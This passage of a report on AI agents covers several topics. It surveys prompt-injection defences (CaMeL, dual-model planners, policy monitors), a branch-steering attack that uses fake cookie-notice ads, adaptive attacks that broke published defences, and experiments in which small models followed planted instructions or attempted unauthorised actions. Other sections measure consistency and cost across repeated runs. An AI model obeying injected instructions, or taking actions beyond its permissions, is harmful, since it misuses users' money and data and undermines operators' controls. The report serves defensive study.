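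| Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One document affecting how the system reads another | A false answer about that document | Tasks that don't divide this way |
| Dual model: a planner handles placeholders for text that only a second, toolless model reads | Untrusted text reaching the planner | False values behind the placeholders | The planner's own reading of the text |
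| Code, then execute: the planner writes a whole program | New steps in the program | False values inside it | Steps it couldn't foresee |
| Context minimisation: the harness deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The message shaping the final answer | A manipulated first query | Details from the message |

For the refund, the planner could write a program that looks up the order, asks a model without tools for the total on the receipt, accepts only a number, and pays that amount. Hidden text could no longer start a second refund or change the card, but it could still make the model answer 1,000 instead of 54.04. A customer could get the same result by printing a false total on the receipt, so the remaining attack amounts to ordinary fraud, and capping the refund at the purchase price deals with it.

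CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes the mechanism. A planner turns the trusted request into restricted Python code, which an interpreter runs. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. The shop's policy could deny any refund whose amount came from a receipt instead of the order database.

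*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite of 97 office-style tasks for agents with tools. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That drop seems modest, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design because its tools have fixed names and its plans are short.

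CaMeL's separation of planner and reader has far greater drawbacks when an agent works by looking at a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to OSWorld, where the planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear without seeing any of them. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, although some small open models did up to 19% better with it than without. Plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, against 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that a given run never reached, so the operator pays for unused output tokens. Each branch also needs one query to describe the screen and another to check that description before the agent acts, and these delays accumulate. However, the harness queries the planner only once, so it doesn't have to resend a growing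 history.

An agent with a fixed plan is also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of the plans include a step to close any cookie notice. An attacker can place an ad that looks like one, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. This requires no injected instruction, because the agent mistakes the ad for a cookie notice. CaMeL's policies help little here, because the effect of clicking at a given position depends on what is on the screen, so a policy can't judge the click from its position.

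These losses all come from cutting the planner off from environmental feedback. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' database example, the agent can't judge whether its query results answer the question because it can't see them. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the agent can't make a plan before reading the email.

### A monitor tested on two small models

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much a monitor helps when the model actually follows planted instructions. They wrote 13 tasks, hid an attacker's instruction in the material the agent would read, and ran two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models are very small by current standards, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences, so the rates are not evidence about frontier models. The strictest monitor allowed only the actions and arguments that the user's task called for, and restricted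 where confidential data could go.

With this monitor in place, the smaller model requested the attacker's action in 64% of 156 runs and the larger one in 84%. The monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 came from the same task, in which the agent was allowed to write a pressure report and the attacker wanted a false statement in it. With a simpler monitor that checked only tool names, the attacker succeeded in 42% of runs on the smaller model and 67% on the larger one.

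The strict monitor did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. The larger model completed 99% of them with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted even without an attacker.

Part of this success comes from the experiment's design, because the monitor's list of permitted actions was the same list that the experimenters used for scoring. A real operator has to write such a list without knowing the right answers. In the experimenters' simulation of a fully compromised model, average harm more than doubled when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing. An operator will also block any legitimate action they don't foresee. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good policy can contain a fooled model, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write good policies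 for messier tasks.

### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

Developers who want fewer limits can argue that cutting an agent's performance on computer tasks by nearly half makes it a poor product, and that if training makes successful injections rare enough, the lost work will outweigh the damage from attacks. Meta presents the Rule of Two as a temporary measure until research enables models to reliably detect and refuse injections. Anthropic has already moved toward fewer limits with "auto mode", which lets its programming agent Claude Code proceed with fewer approval prompts. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reports that Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in 2026, and he takes this as a sign of great confidence in the feature.

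Greater ability doesn't by itself make a model more resistant to planted instructions. In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, the larger model followed them 86% of the time without any defence, compared with 67% for the smaller one. A warning in the prompt cut the larger model's rate to 55% but barely changed the smaller model's. When the experimenters also marked untrusted text and added a detector, the larger model's rate fell to zero, though the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector.

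Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences against injections and related attacks. They beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. The result is a year old and concerns the models and defences of that time, but it shows that a low measured rate can reflect which attacks the testers tried. Willison calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Such a filter is weak because attackers can try repeatedly, and fourteen independent attempts give them a slightly better than even chance of getting past it at least once.

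Better training can replace some limits, depending on how much money a successful attack could take. If training cuts the chance of fooling the shop's agent from 1% to 0.01%, the expected loss from an attempt on a $200 refund falls from $2 to two cents. That is less than the cost of a few seconds of an employee's attention. But an attempt on a $1 million payment still has an expected loss of $100, and the attacker may make thousands of attempts. Better models are therefore a good reason to stop requiring approval for small refunds, but not to remove the cap.

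## Experiments that repeat the same task

Even without an attacker, an agent can handle a request correctly one day and get the identical request wrong the next. Most testers miss this because they run each task once and report the share of tasks the agent completed. That share is a fair forecast of how many requests will succeed overall, but not of whether a request that worked today will work again tomorrow.

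### What one success rate hides

Suppose two agents each average 90% on a test of 100 tasks. One always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. The other has a 90% chance of completing any task, independently on each run. A single run of the test can't reliably distinguish them, but five runs can. On any given task, the second agent has a 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of succeeding all five times.

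Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, summarize this kind of difference with an outcome consistency score. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. A task that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.8² = 0.64.

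| | Always completes the same 90 tasks | 90% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Once a shop knew which ten kinds of request the first agent handles badly, it could use that agent fairly safely by sending those requests to employees. This wouldn't work for the second agent, because any refund might go wrong.

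The score also equals 1 minus twice the probability that two independent runs of a task end differently. That probability is 2p(1 − p), or 18% at p = 0.9. Estimates from a few runs tend to be too high. With five runs, a task with p = 0.9 scores 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate.

Real models with the same average success rate also differ in how consistently they succeed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) covers 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergency tasks, with three runs of each. Two of the models, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash, succeeded in about 59% of runs, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on 42.5%. An agent's average can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall quality scores from five runs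 of the same programming agent had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

### Fifteen models on two tests

In the broadest of these studies, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Every agent attempted every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it and kept reasoning models at their default settings.

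The experimenters then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. They simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, changed the format of data and tool descriptions, and had GPT-4o reword the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work, and used GPT-4o to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

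Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to the disturbances, and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. On the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while success rates range from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

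This flat trend comes partly from how the score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and it had little room to rise because every agent already scored at least 0.84 on it. Weak models can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The agent with a 17% success rate scored 0.80, while one with a 50% success rate scored only 0.55. The temperature settings may also hide some progress, because the six reasoning models, most of them released since late 2025, ran with their usual randomness while many older models ran without it.

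The four agents with the highest success rates do in fact have the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. After allowing for the small number of runs, a score of 0.87 means that about 8% of pairs of runs on the same task ended differently, compared with 28% at a score of 0.55. An 8% disagreement rate is still high for an agent that issues refunds unattended. (Scores from the paper's first version are too low, because its formula gave zero to every task with a mixed record. Readers spotted the mistake.)

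Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Averaged over the dashboard's 15 agents, similarity in the mix of actions is 0.84 and similarity in their sequence is 0.70. Some gap is unavoidable, since two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix but the reverse isn't true. Order can matter a great deal when actions have consequences, such as when an agent pays a refund before checking the returns policy. Token use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

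Tool faults seemed to reduce success less than reworded instructions did. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under a disturbance by its normal rate, and cap the result at 1. Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more under tool faults, but only two did under reworded instructions, where the lowest score was 0.76. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different web search, while the limited set of tools on τ-bench leaves less room for a misreading to cause further errors.

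However, the model saw far fewer errors than the 20% fault rate implies. In the published pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. A fault therefore survives all three retries with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so an error reaches the model in only about 2% of calls. The result is good evidence that agents cope with occasional errors, but it doesn't show how they would cope with a payment service that failed on one call in five.

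Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Another possible explanation is that small models fail the same tasks every time. The researchers give that explanation for a similar pattern on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions.

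The agents' confidence did not reliably show which runs had failed. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were even modestly useful for identifying failures. This makes it unreliable to send an action to a person only when the agent's confidence is low.

The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but the violations that remain aren't necessarily mild. For 10 of the 15 agents, tasks with a violation average medium severity or worse on the dashboard. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for models of every generation. These judgements come from GPT-4o, which is older and weaker than many of the models it judged.

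The study covers only two tests, with one harness for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. Different harnesses could produce different results. The experimenters also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, for example in a file the agents had permission to read or on public websites, and blocked these routes for the final version.

### Newer models and finer comparisons

Tests from the second half of 2026 are smaller but find the same problem in newer models. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated financial data and decided whether it contained a predictable pattern. Each agent analysed each data set three times. Two runs on the same data set reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. There were only 40 data sets, so the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

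Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, stop or divert to another route. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on tasks where it should stop, with pass^3 equal to pass@3. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on those tasks than on the ones where it should go ahead, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the opposite. Almost all the agents did badly on tasks where they should divert. Of the 13 agents, 11 had a pass^3 of zero on these tasks, and the best reached only 0.111. Repeated attempts would not help these agents, because their failures recurred.

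A good result from a single run is partly luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent based on Claude Sonnet that repeated 87 tasks five times. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Tasks with a pass in the saved run tended to score lower when repeated, and tasks with a failure in the saved run tended to score higher. Nearly a quarter of the variation in the saved scores came from which run the testers happened to save.

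Many failures are lapses in which a model omits a step it can carry out. *AeroCopilotBench* ran each model on the same task three times and checked whether required steps omitted in one run appeared in either of the other two. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps did.

Pass-or-fail grades are also too coarse when different failures do different harm. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave two small open models tasks from a simulated medical record system and ran each task five times. They compared both the final grades and the orders the agent placed for tests, medicines and referrals. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of those tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs but not others. On 28, it recorded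 different codes, values or doses between runs.

On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs got the same grade, almost always a fail, even though the agent placed different orders. No agent passed a task every time while changing what it ordered, apart from the wording of a label. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways, but it doesn't show whether strong agents' successes also vary. A benchmark counts a missing order and a wrong dose as the same failure, but they are very different for a patient.

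### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is the random choice of tokens. One different token can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because it may change a command, and the result of that command may change every later step.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but outputs can still vary because of rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because 1,004 rounds down each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010 because 1,008 rounds up.

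*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in 2025, attributes the changes in order mainly to batching, in which a server processes a group of requests together. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's traffic can therefore change the rounding in another user's answer, although no information passes between them. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one the software picks. A common theory is that the order changes because parallel processors finish unpredictably, but the operations that produce a model's output rarely depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating an operation on exactly the same input gives exactly the same result.

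*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical prompts at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Using the same order of addition for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical but increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix for SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

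Bellibatlu and colleagues directly observed the effect of server traffic. When their computer handled one request at a time, 20 identical calls at temperature zero always gave the same answer. When it handled other requests at the same time, 4 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings gave more than one answer. An operator who tests an agent on a machine with no other traffic may therefore see less variation than customers will.

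The environment also varies. Web pages change between attempts at a GAIA question, and τ-bench's simulated customer may word the same request differently. Changing the settings on the agent's own model does not remove these differences.

### Trying to make an agent repeatable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses OSWorld to test which of these sources matter in practice. It starts with a strong agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3, which completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

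The 36% is high for an agent with an average success rate of about 58%. If every task had a 58% chance of success, the agent would complete all ten runs on less than 1% of tasks. Many tasks must therefore be so easy that the agent completes them almost every time, and most of its failures must occur on the rest.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first removed the randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the effect of batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. If the runs had become identical, pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate, but it remained 8 to 13 percentage points lower for all three models, presumably because the screens the agents saw still differed. Making an agent reuse a single plan it had written before starting didn't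 help consistently either.

Determinism can also make an agent fail the same task every time, because it removes the chance that another attempt will take a better path. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that some randomness may help an agent adapt to small changes on the screen.

They had more success changing the instructions and allowing retries. For the "clarified" condition below, they used each task's scoring code to add details missing from the original instruction. For the retries, the agent got up to five more attempts after a failure. In one version it learned only that it had failed, and in the other a simulated user explained what was wrong.

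| Condition | GPT-5, pass^3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^3 | Kimi K2.5, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better in one attempt with clear instructions than in up to six attempts without an explanation. Part of their apparent unreliability therefore came from having to guess what the user wanted. For example, one task asks the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using Google Scholar, and the scoring code accepts only one exact row. Success on that task rose from 0% to 100% when the instructions specified the web page, the columns and which citation counts to use. Real users also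 leave out details, but they don't usually reject a reasonable answer for not matching exactly.

Using lessons from earlier runs gave mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from the clarified instructions, compared successful and failed runs, and turned the differences into a plan for the next attempt. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. The method also needed correct labels showing which earlier runs had succeeded.

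Retries with an explanation helped all three models most, and Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. But the simulated user who wrote the explanations could see evaluation signals, including information about what the scoring code required. A real customer may not notice that a file has the wrong format, let alone describe the error precisely. Even the plain message that an attempt had failed came from the scoring code, and the shop has no such code for new requests. A retry also doesn't recover money already refunded in error.

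## Experiments that measure tokens, money and time

Retries use tokens, and even a single attempt at a problem can use far more tokens on one run than on another. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems four times in OpenHands, an open-source harness for programming agents, for a total of 16,000 runs.

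On average, an agent repairing real software used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a model discussing code with a user over several turns. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the harness resends the growing history with every query. The three tasks also differ in difficulty, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the agent's loop.

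### How much the same task can cost

Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times and found that the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, averaged over all problems. In the most extreme cases, when a run went badly wrong, the gap was thirtyfold, but such runs were rare.

A later experiment supports this reading. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) repeated identical tasks 15 times with another model, Kimi K3, and found a typical spread of 1.34, meaning that roughly two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four runs typically costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the twofold average. The same curve would almost never produce a thirtyfold gap, so something else must explain the extremes.

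One possible cause is a loop of failed actions. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma, an open model from Google, on a set of data analysis tasks. It averaged 18 steps per task with reasoning on and 109 with reasoning off. The longest run without reasoning took 786 steps. Without reasoning, the model attempted 2,757 file edits and 95% of them failed, each failure adding an error message to the history. Reasoning uses extra tokens at every step, but here it saved many more by reducing the number of steps.

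Higher spending did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. For the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats, even on problems that every model solved.

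Cutting off expensive runs could still lose some that would have succeeded. Getting lost makes agents spend more, so the ranking can't show what a spending limit would do. Smékal's experiment suggests that a tight limit can be harmful. Its first version stopped runs at 60 steps, which 112 runs reached. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120, 108 completed successfully.

Some models used many tokens whatever the task. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 problems they all solved and the 100 they all failed. On the problems none of the models solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. Buyers therefore can't tell which agent is cheap from per-token prices alone, especially if many of the tasks are too hard for it.

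### Predicting the bill

Human judgement of a task's difficulty is a weak guide for predicting what a run will cost. Experts had estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a programmer, and 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

The agents were not much better at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the project, then asked it for an estimate instead of a repair. The correlation between estimated and actual tokens was at most 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For two of the older Claude models, estimating cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

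Smékal predicted costs better by running the task once at a low reasoning setting, for about 11 cents, and scaling up from that cost. The correlation rose to 0.72, and the typical error was 36%, compared with 161% for predictions based on other tasks alone. To be 90% sure of covering the cost, an operator would still have to budget 1.9 times the prediction. The trial run is also a full attempt at the task, so the method is most useful to someone who expects to repeat the task or to need a more expensive setting.

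### Thinner task descriptions

Smékal mainly studied how the description of a task affects its cost. The experiment used five SWE-bench Verified tasks, twelve descriptions of each, three levels of reasoning effort and 15 repeats of each combination, for a total of 2,700 runs. Shortening a full specification to a brief account of what the user needs raised token use by 29.7%.

The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7% and a 95% interval that just includes zero. The increase was between 13% and 24% on four of the tasks and 115% on the fifth. The shorter description didn't measurably change the share of tasks solved, but the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement.

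The description's content seemed to matter more than its length. Removing concrete examples of correct behaviour increased the number of steps by 7%, but removing a general statement of the success criteria had no measurable effect. One description gave the agent the solution and was by far the cheapest. Among the other eleven, the raw output of the failing test was the cheapest on four of the five tasks at low reasoning effort. Reasoning effort made a larger difference than any of these changes, with average spend rising from $0.12 per run at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest.

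In the OSWorld experiment on repeatability, clearer instructions made agents succeed more consistently. In this experiment, they reduced the cost but didn't make it more predictable. The spread between runs relative to the average was about the same for every description.

The largest expense differed between the two studies. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that it was rereading cached history, in every phase of the work. In Smékal's runs, it was output, which made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the money. Prices, cache use and the amount of reasoning all differ between the two, so an operator has to check its own bill before deciding whether to trim the history or the reasoning, though taking fewer steps would reduce spending on both.

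Tokens can also be a minor expense. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, estimated the cost of ten agentic applications at public cloud prices. For an agent that runs machine-learning experiments, renting the sandbox made up over 99% of the cost per request. The rental charge continues while the sandbox sits idle waiting for the model's next step, so a slow model can raise the bill without using more tokens.

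### Fixed workflows and freer agents on the same tasks

Researchers have doubted for some time that agents are worth their extra cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) showed that simple strategies, such as calling a model again after a failed test, could match elaborate agents on short programming exercises at far lower cost. *Agentless* (2024) replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing several repairs and testing them. It solved 32% of a smaller SWE-bench set, more than the open-source agents of the time, at about 70 cents per problem. *Efficient Agents* (2025) pared down an agent's components and kept 96.7% of the performance of a leading open-source system on GAIA, while cutting the cost per task from about 40 cents to 23.

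The broadest comparison from 2026 also found a similar advantage for the fixed workflow. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a workflow for each of 19 tasks, then tested the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a free-running loop with the same tools.

| Task | Workflow: success | Workflow: cost per 100 | Agent: success | Agent: cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
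| Questions about company accounts | 75% | $0.12 | 32% | $0.95 |
| Applying tax rules | 50% | $1.01 | 15% | $3.49 |
| Arithmetic with tables | 90% | $0.07 | 97% | $0.69 |
| τ-bench retail | 52% | $4.75 | 56% | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 | 64% | $0.70 | 56% | $1.66 |

The workflow was cheaper on every task, but the agent was more accurate on 7 of the 19. For every hundred retail requests, the agent completed four more than the workflow and cost $2.28 more, or 57 cents per additional success. Most shops would be willing to pay that if the small difference in completion rate is real.

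The workflows also contain knowledge the agent lacked. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them, but gave the agent only the tools, without the order in which to use them. The comparison therefore combines the effects of letting the agent choose its own steps and of withholding expert instructions, and the token costs exclude the researchers' time. A shop with thousands of similar refund requests could easily recover the cost of that work, but one with a few unusual requests might not.

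Extra freedom improves quality on some tasks. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared three ways of aligning 452 classical texts with their translations. An agent cost 1.8 times as much as a single model call and produced alignments with fewer defects. Adding an audit of the agent's work raised the cost to 5.2 times that of the single call, without a statistically established benefit. Such ratios depend on pricing: the agent's cost would have been about four times higher without prompt caching.

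Restricting an agent can also make it more expensive. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), the harness gave the model each instruction only when it was due and named the exact tool to use. This restricted setup cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the freer one. All four models followed the prescribed procedure more closely, in at least 95% of cases, but only the smallest became more accurate, by 6.5 percentage points. The stronger models already made few procedural mistakes, and a model that sees one step at a time can't plan ahead. The operator does get a step-by-step audit trail, which could be worth the extra cost when the agent moves money.

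These results are compatible if cost depends more on the number and length of queries than on how much freedom the model has. A good workflow needs fewer queries because it replaces some of the model's decisions with code, while step-by-step instructions still leave the model to do the work.

Restricting an agent does not always make it more predictable. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a harness that allowed one tool at each stage, validated the outputs and limited retries. Across four combinations of model and task, runs became more alike in one, less alike in two and no different in the fourth. A revised harness reduced token use in all four, but whether it saved time depended on the model.

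### Varying autonomy or authority alone

Two experiments come closer to changing only the agent's autonomy. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compares brief, vague instructions with detailed ones on the same 12 tasks. With detailed instructions, the agent passed more of the intermediate checks, took slightly more steps and cost about the same. It often saved money by avoiding failed uploads and retries.

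In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), four Claude models each worked from ten prompts several times in the same harness. The prompts ranged from a fully specified forecasting model to complete freedom over the modelling. Under the strictest prompt, the choice of Claude model explained only 18% of the variation in predictive power. Most of the rest came from differences between repeated runs, even though the prompt specified exactly what to build.

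Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of autonomy, because a stricter prompt also gives the agent information. If the instructions name the right folder, the agent has one less decision to make and one less thing to find out. Smékal's results show that information alone can change the cost, so a difference in cost between strict and loose prompts could come from either autonomy or information.

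None of the experiments described here varies authority alone. A clean test would give the same agent the same refund requests, prompt and tools, and change only which tool calls the harness carries out or holds for approval. Comparing the shop's last two grants this way would show how much delay approval adds and whether rejected refunds lead to extra queries. Without such a test, the comparisons provide a good deal of evidence about how to organise an agent's work, but very little about how giving an agent more authority affects its use of tokens, money and time.

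### Where the waiting happens

Better results often take longer. *DuMateBench* (2026) covers 20 combinations of agent and model on office work. The best scored 0.85 out of 1, taking 17 minutes and 1.56 million tokens per task. The fastest scored 0.78 in under five minutes, with less than a fifth of the tokens. But in *Towards Understanding Challenges Surrounding Agentic System Design* (2026), Shen, Zhou and colleagues found that a small model with a document search tool was no more accurate than a larger model without one, and took over twice as long.

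Researchers disagree about whether agents spend most of their time waiting for the model or for tools. Yuan and colleagues attributed 71% to 98% of the running time to the model on five sets of tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54% to 73% of the running time for every model tested. Chang and colleagues found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of their ten applications. For the agent that runs experiments, they took 90% of the time.

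Studies disagree about how time divides between the model and its tools even when they use the same test, OSWorld. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), planning and reflection by the model took 76% to 96% of one agent's time. Chang and colleagues used a different model and setup, and found that the simulated desktop took over 70%. They point out that the same application can seem limited by the model when the model is slow, and by its tools when the sandbox is slow. Operators therefore have to measure the split on their own systems to know what to speed up. Doubling the model's speed cuts the total time by 45% if the model takes 90% of it, but by only 5% if the model takes 10%.

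An agent can take almost as long to start up as to do its task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers 144 programming tasks. Preparing the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, while the model took 40% to 45% and tools took 13% to 24%.

Some tool calls also take much longer than average. In *SPORK* (2026), the median call on a web research test took 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Only 15% to 25% of tool calls on GAIA and SWE-bench could run in parallel with the call before them. That is far below the 60% in the earlier batching example, so real agents would save much less time by batching.

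Busy servers add further delay. Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing a server from 15 to 20, which exhausted the memory that held their cached histories. The share of input served from the cache fell from 99% to 17%, and each agent's text generation slowed from 30 tokens per second to 17. In *JS²* (2026), waiting in the queue became the main source of model delay as the load grew.

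Saving tokens doesn't necessarily save time. In *AgentPRO* (2026), an optimised harness cut token use by 42% but delay by only 7%. A likely reason is that cached input is quick to process. Yuan and colleagues found that producing output took at least 91% of the model's time when the cache worked. The optimised harness also failed 5 of the 115 tasks. The researchers had chosen all 115 because the original harness had completed them, so some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

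### Guessing the next step

An agent normally waits for one action to finish before choosing the next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from computer processors, which start on instructions before knowing whether the program will need them. While a slow model or tool is still working, a faster model guesses its result, and the harness starts the call that would follow from that guess. If the real result leads to the same call, that call has already started. Otherwise the harness discards the guessed work and proceeds from the real result, so the agent takes the same actions as it would without guessing.

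On τ-bench's retail tasks, the faster model guessed what the customer would ask next and which calls the agent would then need. It got 22% to 38% of the calls right. A guess took two or three seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message, so the details of an order could be ready before the customer finished asking.

The saving depends on how often the guesses are right and how quickly they arrive. Let p be the chance that at least one of k different guesses is right, and let s = α/(α + β), where α is the average speed of the guesser and β that of the real call. Over a long run, Ye and colleagues derive

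share of time saved = s × p/(1 + p)

extra tokens, as a share of the original = k − (k + s) × p/(1 + p).

Even instant and perfect guesses reduce the total time by only half, because this version of the method doesn't guess ahead during a step that it has already guessed correctly. Ye and colleagues measured the first two quantities below in chess games played by GPT-5. The last two columns show the results of the formulas for an instant guesser, with s = 1.

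| Guesses per move | At least one right | Time saved | Most time the formula allows | Extra tokens by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% | 24% | 52% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% | 29% | 112% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% | 35% | 159% |

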